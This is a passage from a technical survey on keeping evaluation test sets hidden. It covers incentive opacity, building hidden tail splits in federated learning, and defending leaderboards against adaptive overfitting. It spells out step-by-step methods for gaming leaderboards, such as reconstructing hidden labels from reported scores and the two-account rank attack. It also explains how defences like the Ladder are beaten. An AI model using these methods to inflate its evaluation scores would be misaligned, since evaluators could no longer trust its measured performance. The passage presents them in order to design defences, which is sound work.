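The proposed remedy is to keep correcting the test set. In each round the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage, for example from users' complaints or an audit of the languages it tests, and is more likely to find large gaps than small ones. It then moves a share ρ of its test weight to tasks in and around the gap. Truong and colleagues show that the expected loss is then at most the smaller of two quantities:

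- m/(m + |F|), which is small in early rounds because the developer has seen little;
- (1 − ρ)^t × √(D₀/2) + ε, which shrinks over time as the evaluator fills the gaps.

D₀ measures how far the original tests were from society's priorities. With ρ = 0.1, the part that depends on D₀ falls to about 35% of its starting value after ten rounds.

The remaining term, ε, comes from corrections that are too narrow or slightly off target, and it doesn't shrink with time. In the paper's main text, ε disappears if corrections are very small, but in the appendix proof it doesn't depend on their size. Going by the proof, correction brings the bound down to a floor, and it fully restores alignment only if each correction covers the whole range of tasks in the right proportions. In the run that Truong and colleagues used to check the theorem, ε was about 0.4, a very high floor for a guarantee.

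### How many tasks to use in each round

An evaluator who uses more tasks gets a more precise score but reveals more about its tests. Truong and colleagues add up the two costs for a system that has been running for a long time:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(a + k), with a = ρ|F|.

The first term is the variance of the score, where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across tasks. The second is the bound on the harm from leakage. Old observations go out of date as the evaluator changes its tests, so the developer never has more than about k/ρ useful ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of tasks:

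k* = σa / (√a − σ).

Take 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Then a = 40, √a is about 6.32, and

k* = (0.4 × 40) / (6.32 − 0.4) ≈ 2.7.

The evaluator should therefore use about three tasks a round, which gives a total loss of 0.123. Using one task would raise the loss to 0.184 because the score would be too noisy, and using ten would raise it to 0.216 because they would reveal too much. The best number of tasks would be higher if correction were faster, the pool of tasks were larger or the results were noisier. If σ² is at least as large as a, the formula no longer applies and the evaluator should use as many tasks as it can.

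Three tasks is very few if each task is a single question. The average would have a standard error of 0.23, so a model with a true score of 0.80 could easily get 0.57. The formula gives such a small number because it squares the error before adding it to the harm from leakage, and because it uses an upper bound for that harm. An evaluator comparing two similar models would need many more questions. The advice is more sensible if each task is a whole benchmark with hundreds of questions, which the definition allows.

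Truong and colleagues compared the formula with a simulation, using a standard deviation of √2, although scores between 0 and 1 can't have one above 0.5. With a correction rate of 0.1, the formula gave 11.5 tasks, while 34 worked best in the simulation. With a rate of 0.01, the formula gave 9.7, while 3 worked best. They note that a wide range of choices did almost equally well at the higher rate. Faster correction favoured using more tasks, as the formula predicts, but the formula is only a rough guide to how many.

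### The simulated developers

The simulation used data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models. Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers to its 13,542 questions and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about only 90 of these tasks, and those 90 required only four of the skills. A simulated developer then divided a fixed budget among all eight skills.

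Welfare stayed well below the best possible level when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many it published. When the evaluator hid them, a developer came close to that level if it knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to practise on. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

In a longer simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tests. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The total loss was at least 90 times larger under the worst combination of correction rate and number of tasks than under the best. It was largest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated them slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many real benchmarks do.

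The simulation used MMLU-Pro data to determine which skills each task needed, but it took the developer's behaviour from the theory, so it can't show that real developers would broaden their training. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and may be inconsistent, and that practical difficulties may slow real developers' attempts to exploit a test. They also concede that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

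The most awkward limitation may be the supply of new tests. HELM, Stanford's suite of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. At that pace, a weekly leaderboard would get a new benchmark about every 13 weeks.

### Hidden weights and risk

Economists and officials proposed this kind of secrecy long before anyone applied it to AI. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of a subject their examination would cover. It also cites a 2004 article in the *British Medical Journal* that recommended less predictable assessments for English hospitals, which had been gaming a published list of performance indicators.

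Ederer and colleagues analyse an employer who pays a worker for results on two tasks and wants a reasonable amount of each. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If a published formula pays the same rate for both, the worker does only the easier one. Offering a choice between two published formulas doesn't solve the problem, because the worker can pick the formula that pays more for the easier task.

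The employer can instead announce two formulas, one favouring each task, and toss a coin to choose between them, without telling the worker the result until the work is done. A worker who does only one task will be badly paid half the time, so a cautious worker does some of both. The worker in this model knows what both tasks are but not how they will be weighted, so the employer hides much less than an evaluator who conceals which classes it tests.

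The coin toss works only on people who dislike risk. The average rate of pay is the same for both tasks, so a worker who cares only about average pay will still do the easier one. Workers who dislike risk will want more money to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better for the employer if the worker has no private information, if the worker isn't cautious enough to do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care much about balance. They also prove that secrecy can be better for the employer, for instance if the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if the worker is very cautious and the employer can measure results accurately.

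In the maths, coding and Swahili example, the developer in Truong and colleagues' game spreads its effort because it gets less and less from concentrating on a single skill, not because it is cautious in this sense. If it could trade one skill for another at a constant rate, it would put all its effort into the task it thought most likely to come up, and hiding the tests wouldn't broaden its training.

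Real participants probably differ in both respects. A small hospital that depends on a consortium's payments might respond to hidden weights by keeping its rare cases in the training data, or it might leave the consortium. A large hospital that could withstand a financially bad year would have less reason to do either.

### When participants guess wrong

Hiding a rule also makes it harder for the evaluator to predict how people will respond. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for decisions such as bank loans, where applicants can change how they look on paper without becoming more likely to repay.

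Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with an honest credit score of at least 60, and any applicant can inflate their score by up to ten points, for example by taking out extra credit cards. If the bank publishes its rule, it can require a score of 70, which everyone with an honest score of at least 60 can reach and nobody else can.

If the bank keeps the bar secret, applicants have to guess it from what happened to their friends. Say they guess 69. Applicants with honest scores from 60 to 69 inflate them to 69 and stop, while those between 69 and 70 think they are already safe. The bank rejects all of them, although it wanted to lend to every one. The guess was wrong only about scores between 69 and 70, but it led to mistakes about everyone between 60 and 70. (A guess of 71 would have done much less damage, because only applicants between 60 and 61 would have missed out.)

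Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with a published one. In their experiments on a large set of loan requests, this difference could be quite large, and secrecy especially hurt applicants with few social connections, who had fewer past decisions to learn from. The difference can also be negative, because applicants' wrong guesses about the rule sometimes cancel out the bank's mistakes.

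A federated server could run into the same trouble if it paid clients only when tail accuracy passed a secret threshold. Honest clients that believed the threshold was 0.85 might stop there when it was really 0.88. The server could avoid most of this by publishing the threshold, or by raising the payment gradually with tail accuracy so that a client whose guess was slightly wrong would lose only a little money. The comparison with loans is imperfect because training on more tail pictures usually improves the model, while taking out more credit cards doesn't make an applicant better at repaying.

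### Conditions that favour each choice

A consortium worried about melanomas can name them and test for them, so it should probably tell the hospitals that melanomas count, give melanomas enough weight that hospitals don't gain by leaving them out, and keep only the test images secret. The case for publishing the goal is even stronger if the hospitals need guidance on which data to collect, can't afford unpredictable payments, or have to meet a fixed threshold.

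Withholding the goal makes more sense if the evaluator suspects that its tests miss something and the participants are likely to know what it is. For example, doctors may know of rare conditions that the model often gets wrong, even if the server has no pictures of them. But the hidden score has to count towards the reward, and the doctors have to believe that a wide range of conditions could be tested.

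The decision also depends on whether participants can raise the hidden score without improving anything. Kim and colleagues prove that moving weight from public to private tests never makes their metric easier to manipulate, assuming clients can raise the private score only by raising welfare. That assumption is hard to guarantee. In their stylised simulation, shifting the weight narrowed the gap but slightly reduced welfare.

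An evaluator could combine the two approaches by publishing the melanoma share of the reward and basing another share on conditions that it doesn't name in advance. The second share would need regular additions to the test set. If the test stays the same for years, participants will eventually work out what it covers, so the evaluator might as well publish the goal at the start so that honest participants can work towards it.

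## Building a hidden split that can measure the tail

A consortium that wants to score its model on hidden melanoma images must first decide whose outcomes count, collect images from the population the model will serve, label them, and set them aside before participants receive anything.

### Choosing, collecting and labelling

The groups in the Fashion-MNIST experiment were classes of clothing, but a group can also be the patients of one hospital, or people with dark skin. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) warn in *FeDa4Fair* of an "illusion of fairness" in federated learning, where a model looks fair on the server's average but is unfair at individual clients. One hospital's data may be biased against an ethnic group and another's against women, and a single score for the whole federation can miss both. To score each group separately, the evaluator should record the hospital, sex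 and other relevant details of every test case. Kim and colleagues suggest calculating a separate Price of Gaming for each group and watching the worst one as well as the average.

The examples should come from wherever people will use the model. If family doctors will photograph moles with their phones, a test made of photographs from a specialist clinic may mismeasure the model's performance for every group. Medical competitions often have this problem. According to *OpenFL*, a paper on federated learning software, the competitions' data usually come from a few institutions under very controlled conditions, so it often remains unclear how well even the winning methods work on ordinary patients.

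Labelling errors affect a model's score more than they affect the difference between two models' scores. Suppose that 10% of the "melanomas" in the three-hospital example are really moles. The honest model recognises 80% of true melanomas and mistakes 10% of moles for melanomas, so its measured score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. The gaming model recognises 60% of true melanomas and mistakes 4% of moles for melanomas, so it scores 0.544. Both scores are too low, the honest model's by 0.07, but the measured difference of 0.186 is close to the true difference of 0.20. Labellers shouldn't see the model's predictions, because they may defer to them in doubtful cases and so make the model look better than it is.

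The evaluator should separate the hidden examples from the training data by person, not just by image. Two photographs of the same mole are nearly the same example, and a model that trained on one has an unfair advantage on the other. Bledsoe, for example, split his data by writer. Separating people is harder in a federation, because the hospitals already have their images and the server can't check them for duplicates. New patients are probably the safest test cases, if the hospitals agree to keep them out of training.

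### A matched pair of splits

Kim and colleagues' public and hidden splits had no classes in common, so separating overfitting from neglect of the tail took an assumption about a third test set. An evaluator can avoid this by collecting head and tail examples from one source, shuffling each class and dealing it out between the two splits. That gives four scores, which allow three useful comparisons:

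| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Public head against hidden head | The model fits the public head examples too closely |
| Public tail against hidden tail | The model fits the public tail examples too closely |
| Hidden head against hidden tail | The tail is harder, or training has neglected it |

The first two comparisons don't need an aligned run. The examples were split at random, so a model not fitted to the public examples should do equally well on both splits. With 1,000 head pictures in each split and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The 5.8-point advantage on public head pictures estimated earlier for the gaming run would therefore be clearly detectable, while the 1.2 points estimated for the aligned run could easily be due to chance.

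The third comparison needs a baseline, because a gap between head and tail may exist without gaming. But unlike the gap between a head-only public score and a hidden tail score, it doesn't mix the difficulty of the tail with overfitting to the public examples.

Some of Kim and colleagues' other runs allow a rough check on the second comparison. When the tail counted toward the public metric, they also scored public tail pictures but published only the combined figure. If public head accuracy did not depend on the tail's share, public tail accuracy in the gaming runs was about 0.847 with a share of 0.3 and 0.850 with a share of 0.6. Accuracy on tail pictures that the clients held was 0.847 and 0.851. In the aligned runs, the two accuracies were within a point of each other. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it if no client had trained on the public tail pictures.

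Publishing tail examples leaves fewer for the hidden split, so the evaluator might divide the tail unevenly. With 1,500 melanomas, it could publish 200 to show the hospitals what counts and keep 1,300 hidden. Comparing the public and hidden melanomas would then reliably detect only a difference of six points or more. An evaluator that wants to conceal which classes matter can still publish a mixture of all classes, as long as it doesn't say how it will weight them.

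### How many tail examples are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect the fall in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, from 0.898 to 0.862. If p is a model's true accuracy, its measured accuracy on n random examples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances add up when the evaluator compares two models on separate sets of n examples, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √(0.2106 / n).

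| Tail images per run | Standard error | Size of the fall in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.032 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 1,270 | 0.013 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.0065 | 5.5 | over 99% |

"Detecting" here means finding a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. That requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To find a real fall 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The number of images needed is therefore

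n = 2.8² × 0.2106 / 0.036² ≈ 1,270.

The 200 hidden melanomas in the three-hospital example were enough only because the fall was so large. A drop from 0.80 to 0.60 is about 4.5 standard errors with 200 images. If accuracy starts at 0.898, 200 images give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about ten points. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many images, and a fall of 1.8 points would take about 4,800.

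Scoring each class separately can require more images or fewer, depending on how concentrated the loss is. Detecting a 3.6-point fall in any of five classes takes roughly 1,270 images of each, or more than 6,000 in all. But if the entire loss fell on shirts, cutting their accuracy from 70% to 52%, about 110 shirts would be enough. Five separate tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so an evaluator checking several classes should use a stricter threshold. With a 1% threshold for each class, the evaluator would need about 165 shirts.

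### Using the same images for both models

These figures assume that each model gets its own test images. If the evaluator scores both models on the same images, it needs fewer, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. Only the images on which the models disagree matter. In an invented example with 1,000 images, the results might be:

| | Gaming model right | Gaming model wrong |
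|---|---|---|
| Aligned model right | 842 | 56 |
| Aligned model wrong | 20 | 82 |

The accuracies are again 0.898 and 0.862. Write b for the share of images that only the aligned model gets right (0.056) and c for the share that only the gaming model gets right (0.020). The standard error is now

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n] = √(0.0747 / n).

About 450 images would give 80% power, roughly a third as many as before. The reduction depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. If the mistakes were unrelated, the formula would give the same number of images as for separate test sets. Models that come from the same clients and mostly the same data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so reusing the images should usually help. This requires keeping either the old model or its answer to each image, not just its score.

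More test images can't remove the variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues varied the tail's share of the metric across three all-honest runs. These runs should have differed only by chance, and their tail accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.006. Three runs are too few for a good estimate, but if this figure is roughly right, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0085 even with unlimited test images. An evaluator with 1,270 images per run would then detect the fall about 65% of the time instead of 80%, and would need more than 2,000 to get back to 80%. Training several models of each kind would reduce this variation, but a working federation rarely has the resources to do so.

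### The shortage of rare cases

Classes are often neglected because they are rare, which also makes it hard to collect enough examples. If melanomas make up 5% of skin photographs, an evaluator that samples at random has to label about 25,000 photographs to find 1,270 melanomas. If they make up 1%, it has to label 127,000. The hospitals also can't train the model on melanomas in the hidden split, so a larger test may make the model somewhat worse on the group the test is meant to protect.

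It takes less work to look for melanomas directly, for example in records of confirmed diagnoses, and then add moles from the same clinics and period. Collecting extra melanomas distorts overall accuracy but not the accuracy for each class, so the evaluator has to recalculate overall accuracy using the real proportions, for example 0.95 times the accuracy on moles plus 0.05 times the accuracy on melanomas. The moles and melanomas should come from the same places because a model can learn to recognise a clinic's camera instead of the disease. If all the melanomas came from one cancer centre, such a model could score well and still be useless to a family doctor.

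Scoring the same 200 melanomas in all 40 rounds doesn't make up for having so few. If they happen to be unusually easy, the score will be too high in every round. An evaluator with only 200 melanomas can still detect large falls in the score, and it can add new cases each year, but it shouldn't treat a steady score as evidence that nothing has changed.

### Where the examples can come from

The server can't just ask the clients to hand over their rare cases. It can collect a small set of its own, or send the model to people who have suitable data. The choice determines who can see the test and who could bias it:

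| Source of the score | Who can see the examples | Who could bias the score |
|---|---|---|
| A small trusted set that guides training | The server's staff and labellers | Insiders, or outsiders who plant bad examples in data collected from the internet |
| A server-side validation set that weights the clients | The server's staff and labellers | Whoever chooses the groups and how much each counts |
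| Tests that other clients run | Each client sees its own | Any client that reports falsely |
| Tests at institutions outside the training | Each institution sees its own | An institution that selects easy patients or labels them badly |

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) shows how a server can use about 100 clean examples to protect training from clients that send harmful updates. The server collects the examples itself, for instance by asking employees to type on their phones or by paying people to label digits. In each round it trains on these examples and compares the direction of its own update with that of each client's. It ignores updates that point the opposite way, scales the others to the same length and gives more weight to those that agree with its own. When 20% of the clients attacked a Fashion-MNIST model, ordinary averaging had an error rate of up to 90%, while this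 method never exceeded 14%.

The examples have to cover the right classes, though. When Cao and colleagues took all 100 examples from one class, the Fashion-MNIST error rate was 90% even without an attack, no better than guessing among ten classes. With 60 from one class, the error rate was 15% without an attack and 90% under two of the attacks. A trusted set with only head classes would probably defend poorly against the gaming clients in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the clients' updates would point in much the same direction as the server's.

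In *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the server looks for neglected classes by testing every client's model on each class of a balanced validation set. A client gets more weight if its model does better than the others', especially on a class where the models are generally weak. In one experiment, 70% of the clients had no pictures from two of ten classes, much as if they had dropped a tail. Accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero with most other methods, but FedVal largely prevented this. On a set of handwritten characters in which digits were about four times as common as letters, it raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% to 53% with little loss of accuracy on the rest.

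Valadi and colleagues recommend just ten validation examples per class, far fewer than the 1,270 needed here, but their server only has to distinguish useful models from very bad ones and can try again in every round. Ten pictures from each of five tail classes would measure tail accuracy with a standard error of more than four points, which is larger than the whole fall in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

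Neither of these sets can serve as the hidden test split, because the server uses them to decide what the model learns. Valadi and colleagues' server also tunes one of its settings on the validation set in every round. A score on those examples would tend to be too high for the same reason a public validation score is, even though no client saw them. The server needs a separate set of tail examples to measure welfare.

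### Tests that other clients run

The clients together have far more rare cases than the server could collect. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, let them test the shared model on their own data. They were looking for backdoors, where an attacker secretly teaches a model to mislabel particular inputs, such as cars in front of a striped background. Each round works as follows:

1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and about 20 earlier ones.
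2. Each client measures how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next.
3. A client votes to reject the new model if its changes look unusual compared with the earlier ones.
4. The server discards the model if enough clients vote against it.

On a set of colour photographs, both this method and a version in which the server did all the checking caught every attack when they compared the new model with 20 earlier ones. But the server wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest models, while the clients, with five votes needed to reject, wrongly rejected only 2% to 3%. Andreina and colleagues argue that the variety of the clients' data is itself an advantage, partly because an attacker can't know what all of it looks like.

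Clients can also lie, which is why the method needs a quorum and an honest majority among the voters. Even if most clients are honest, a random draw can pick too many who aren't. If nine of 30 clients are gaming the metric and the server draws ten voters, at least five of the ten will be gaming clients in about 10% of rounds, enough to reject a good model. In about 2% of rounds there will be six or more, enough to keep a bad one. The method also looks for sudden changes, and a client that had left out its tail pictures since the first round would cause none, so even honest voters might have nothing to object to.

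Kim and colleagues used client-held tests in several of their secondary experiments, where W was the average accuracy on the clients' own tail pictures. That worked because the simulated clients all reported truthfully. In a real federation, some of the reports would come from the clients that were doing the harm. (Auditing some of the clients is one way to check.)

Even honest reports can mislead if they come from an unrepresentative set of clients. *On noisy evaluation in federated hyperparameter tuning* (Kuo, 2024) reports experiments in which clients were more likely to take part in a model's evaluation if the model did well on their data. The scores were too optimistic and led the researchers to choose worse models. Testing on only a few clients also led to worse choices, especially when the clients' data differed a lot. A server that relies on volunteers might receive scores mostly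 from large hospitals with modern cameras, where the model works best.

Privacy protection can make small falls even harder to see. Differential privacy, a common method, adds random noise to a result so that nobody can infer whether a particular client took part. In Kuo's set-up, the noise grows with the number of evaluations and shrinks with the number of clients. With 16 evaluations, ten clients and a privacy setting that Kuo calls generous, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. That alone could hide much of a 3.6-point fall, however many images each client had.

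### Tests at outside institutions

An institution that took no part in the training and earns nothing from the public score has less reason to lie. The largest trial of such tests has been in brain tumour imaging. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, which began in 2021, researchers compete to build models that outline tumours on MRI scans. *OpenFL* describes it as the first competition on federated learning. Contestants worked on methods for training a shared model and on models that had to perform well at hospitals whose data the models had never seen. The organisers combined scans from an existing international collection with scans at independent institutions around the world.

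The scans stayed at these institutions, and the organisers sent the models there using a platform called MedPerf. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* reports that the challenge tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Smaller pilot studies used the platform for other tasks, such as outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation, and one included private data.

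Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, found that the models generally worked well across the 32 institutions, but that the worst cases revealed failures specific to certain data. A test at two or three hospitals could easily have missed those failures, which is a good reason to test in many places. They are also a reason to publish more than an average. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a review of tumour-measuring software, gives the best team's average scores in the 2024 challenge as 0.73 to 0.76 for three parts of the tumour, where 1 means the model's outline matches the expert's exactly. These averages would look much the same if the model had failed badly at one small hospital.

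The 2024 challenge used a dataset with 1,251 training cases, 219 validation cases and 570 test cases. Even a test set of 570 would be rather small for detecting a modest fall in performance on a rare type of tumour, because if 5% of the cases were of that type, there would be fewer than 30 of them.

Outside institutions can still bias a test without meaning to. They may contribute the patients whose records are easiest to find, or draw tumour outlines by different rules. A coordinator could send every site the same few scans to label, which would show how far their labels differ. The coordinator also has to make sure that a site's scans aren't already in the training data, particularly if the site belongs to the same research network as the hospitals that trained the model.

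### Combining scores from several sites

Once several hospitals have tested the model, the server has to combine their results into one figure. The obvious method is to average their scores and give more weight to hospitals with more images, but this can go badly wrong. In an invented example, two hospitals report how many melanomas the model recognised:

| | All test images | Melanomas | Recognised | Score |
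|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 90 | 54 | 0.60 |

The model recognised 63 of 100 melanomas, so the correct figure is 0.63. Weighting the two scores by the total number of images gives 0.85, because Hospital A has most of the images but hardly any of the melanomas. A simple average gives 0.75, and either mistake could hide serious harm to the tail.

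*FLAM* (Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues, 2026) compared the average of clients' scores, weighted by each client's number of examples, with the score a server would get from all the data in one place. The two always matched for overall accuracy, because weighting by the number of examples cancels each client's division by that number, but they often differed for other measures. The largest difference among the classification measures was 0.39, for a version of precision (for example, the share of the model's "melanoma" labels that are correct). The differences grew as the clients' data became less alike, so they are likely to be largest when a few hospitals have most of the rare cases.

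Their solution is for each client to report, for each class, how many examples the model labelled correctly, how many it missed and how many it wrongly assigned to that class. The server then adds up the counts and calculates the score once. In their experiments, this gave the same results as testing on all the data together.

The counts reveal more than a score does, including how many melanoma patients each hospital has. Stricker and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let a server learn a combined statistic without seeing each client's contribution. But those methods would also make false reports harder to spot. The correct formula does not protect against false counts. If Hospital B claimed 81 recognised melanomas instead of 54, the combined score would be exactly 0.90.

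## Keeping the split hidden through repeated use

Every score a server reports on its hidden split reveals a little about the answers. With enough scores, participants can raise their result on the split without seeing the examples or building a better model.

### Working out the answers from the scores

Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser tells contestants what share of each answer sheet is correct. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can still get a good score:

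1. Fill in 400 sheets by tossing a coin for every answer, and submit them all.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. A sheet that scored 48% now has 52% right.
3. Answer each question the way most of the 400 sheets now answer it, and submit the result.

With n questions, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points here. After the reversals no sheet is below 50%, and the average sheet is above it by 1/√(2πn), or about 1.3 points. One such sheet is nearly useless, but the majority of k sheets does much better. On a typical question, the number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, with a standard deviation of √k/2. Dividing the first figure by the second gives √(2k/πn), so the final sheet's score is about

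Φ(√(2k/πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

| Random sheets submitted | Score on 1,000 questions | Score on 10,000 questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% | 50% |

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran this attack on 1,000 examples and raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Someone who submitted 400 random sheets and kept the best one would score only about 55% by luck.

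In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt tried a version that discards the losing sheets instead of reversing them. They used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final sheet did far better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000. This result supports the recommendation in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) to rank contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

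A client in federated learning can't carry out the attack so easily, because it doesn't have the test images and the server averages its update with everyone else's. The attack is still possible without the images, since *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that it also works with random functions in place of answer sheets. But a milder problem is more likely. Clients honestly keep the changes that were followed by a higher score and drop the rest, and some of the changes they keep will have helped only on the particular test images.

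### Reporting less

The safest defence is to report no scores until the end, as Netflix did with its test subset. An organiser who wants to give participants some feedback can instead limit the number of scores. As long as the attacker's gain is small, it is about √(k/n)/π, so to keep it below ε the organiser can report about

k ≈ 10ε²n

exact scores. If the server in the Fashion-MNIST experiment had reported an exact score on 5,000 hidden examples after each of its 40 rounds, the attack could have gained 2.8 points, assuming yes-or-no labels and an attacker who controlled every submission. That is most of the 3.6-point fall that the hidden split was there to detect.

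Rounding scores does little to stop the attack. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt show that the attack works even if the organiser rounds to the nearest 1/√n, which is about three percentage points with 1,000 examples. The attacker only needs to know whether each sheet scored above or below 50%.

Even a leaderboard that shows only ranks can reveal all the hidden answers. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who submits a random answer sheet from the first account, then changes one answer and submits the sheet from the second. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that question. The attacker then changes another answer on the better sheet and submits it from the lower-ranked account, which overtakes the other only if the change was correct. Repeating this gives the attacker a perfect score after about one submission per question.

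### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt propose reporting a score only when it is a clear improvement. For each submission, the organiser:

1. calculates the score on the hidden examples;
2. compares it with the best score reported to that participant so far;
3. reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a step η, if it is better by more than η;
4. otherwise repeats the old best score.

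This defeats the random sheets because, even with a step of zero, an average of only six or seven in 400 beat all the earlier ones. The attacker therefore learns something useful about only those few, instead of all 400.

The rule also guarantees that, under any other strategy, the reported best score after k submissions differs from the true accuracy of the best submission by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With exact scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). The participant learns only when the reported score rose and to what value, and the proof works by counting the possible lists of these rises. Because the score can rise at most about 1/η times, there are relatively few such lists, and so relatively few models that the participant could have been led to submit. With enough examples, the hidden split will measure all of them fairly accurately. Blum and Hardt also prove that no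 method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of step, it limits the error to about 16 points with 95% confidence. Zheng estimates that a precision of one point requires about a million examples. The rule did much better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's attack on 4,000 labels, where the remaining bias was no larger than what the best random answer sheet gained by chance. When they applied the rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photography contest, the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own.

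A federated server would have another problem with the Ladder, because it never reports a decline. If clients began to neglect the tail, they would still see the previous best score. The server would have to monitor the exact score itself and warn them some other way.

### Attacks on the Ladder

Choosing the step is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that replaces it with a statistical test. Zheng found a simple way to beat it. The attacker submits a sheet with equal numbers of yeses and noes and then swaps one yes with one no at a time. If both new answers are right, the error falls by 2/n, while the test requires a fall of only about 1.4/n. The organiser therefore reports the improvement, and the attacker keeps the swap. (Changing a single answer wouldn't work, because the fall and the requirement would both be 1/n.)

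The original Ladder is vulnerable to participants with several accounts. Zheng shows that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and that someone who opens a new account for every submission gets the same information as from an ordinary leaderboard. This could be a problem in a federation whose clients report anonymously, because the server couldn't tell which scores each client had already received. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each participant, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

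Hardt's attack uses answers the attacker may already know. The attacker deliberately gets these easy questions wrong at first, then corrects a few at a time. Each correction lifts the next random answer sheet above the previous best score, so the organiser keeps reporting new scores. Hardt's repair, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. It reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−0.4). With n = 10,000 examples, the error would fall from 4.6 points to 2.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

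In Hardt's simulations, the attack mostly failed once the noise was three times as large as the chance variation among random sheets. By the formula above, noise of that size would cut the attacker's score from 69% to 56% in the 400-sheet case. With 5,000 test examples, the noise would have a standard deviation of about two points, which would make the reports less useful to honest clients. The server could still use the exact score for its own decisions.

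Small test sets are the hardest to protect. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a medical contest with 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submitted a model for each variable, kept the last one that improved the reported score, and then tried adding each of the others. After ten passes, the Ladder showed an error of about 0.4, but the expected error on the final test was still about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

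Their fix is to report an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes small improvements harder to spot. An organiser could also stop this attack by limiting submissions, since ten passes require almost 10,000.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different approach called Thresholdout, which releases a figure from the hidden data only when a participant has started to overfit. When a participant asks how accurate a model is, the method compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the hidden data. If the two are close, the participant learns only that they are close. If they aren't, the participant receives the hidden figure with random noise added.

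If a model scores 0.90 on the training data and 0.89 on the hidden data, the method reports 0.90. If it scores 0.96 and 0.90, the participant sees the hidden score with some noise added, something like 0.91. The noise comes from differential privacy and limits how much any single hidden example can influence the answer, so participants can't work out its label.

The number of questions the method can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, n, provided that the participant overfits no more than about n² times. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule, that the number of safe uses grows roughly as n². Both are growth rates, so a set of a few hundred examples may still allow very few uses.

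A federated server doesn't have the clients' training data, but it could compare the public validation split with the hidden one if both contained the same kinds of examples. In Kim and colleagues' gaming run, the public head score and the hidden tail score ended up 11 points apart, so the method would have reported the hidden score round after round and soon exhausted its budget. With the matched splits described in the previous section, the server could compare scores on public and hidden tail pictures, and in most rounds it would only have to confirm that they agreed.

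### How much overfitting researchers have found

These attacks show what could happen, but ordinary researchers don't submit random answers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two image datasets whose test sets researchers had been reusing for years. They followed the original collection procedures and scored a wide range of published models on the new images. Every model did worse than on the original test sets, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

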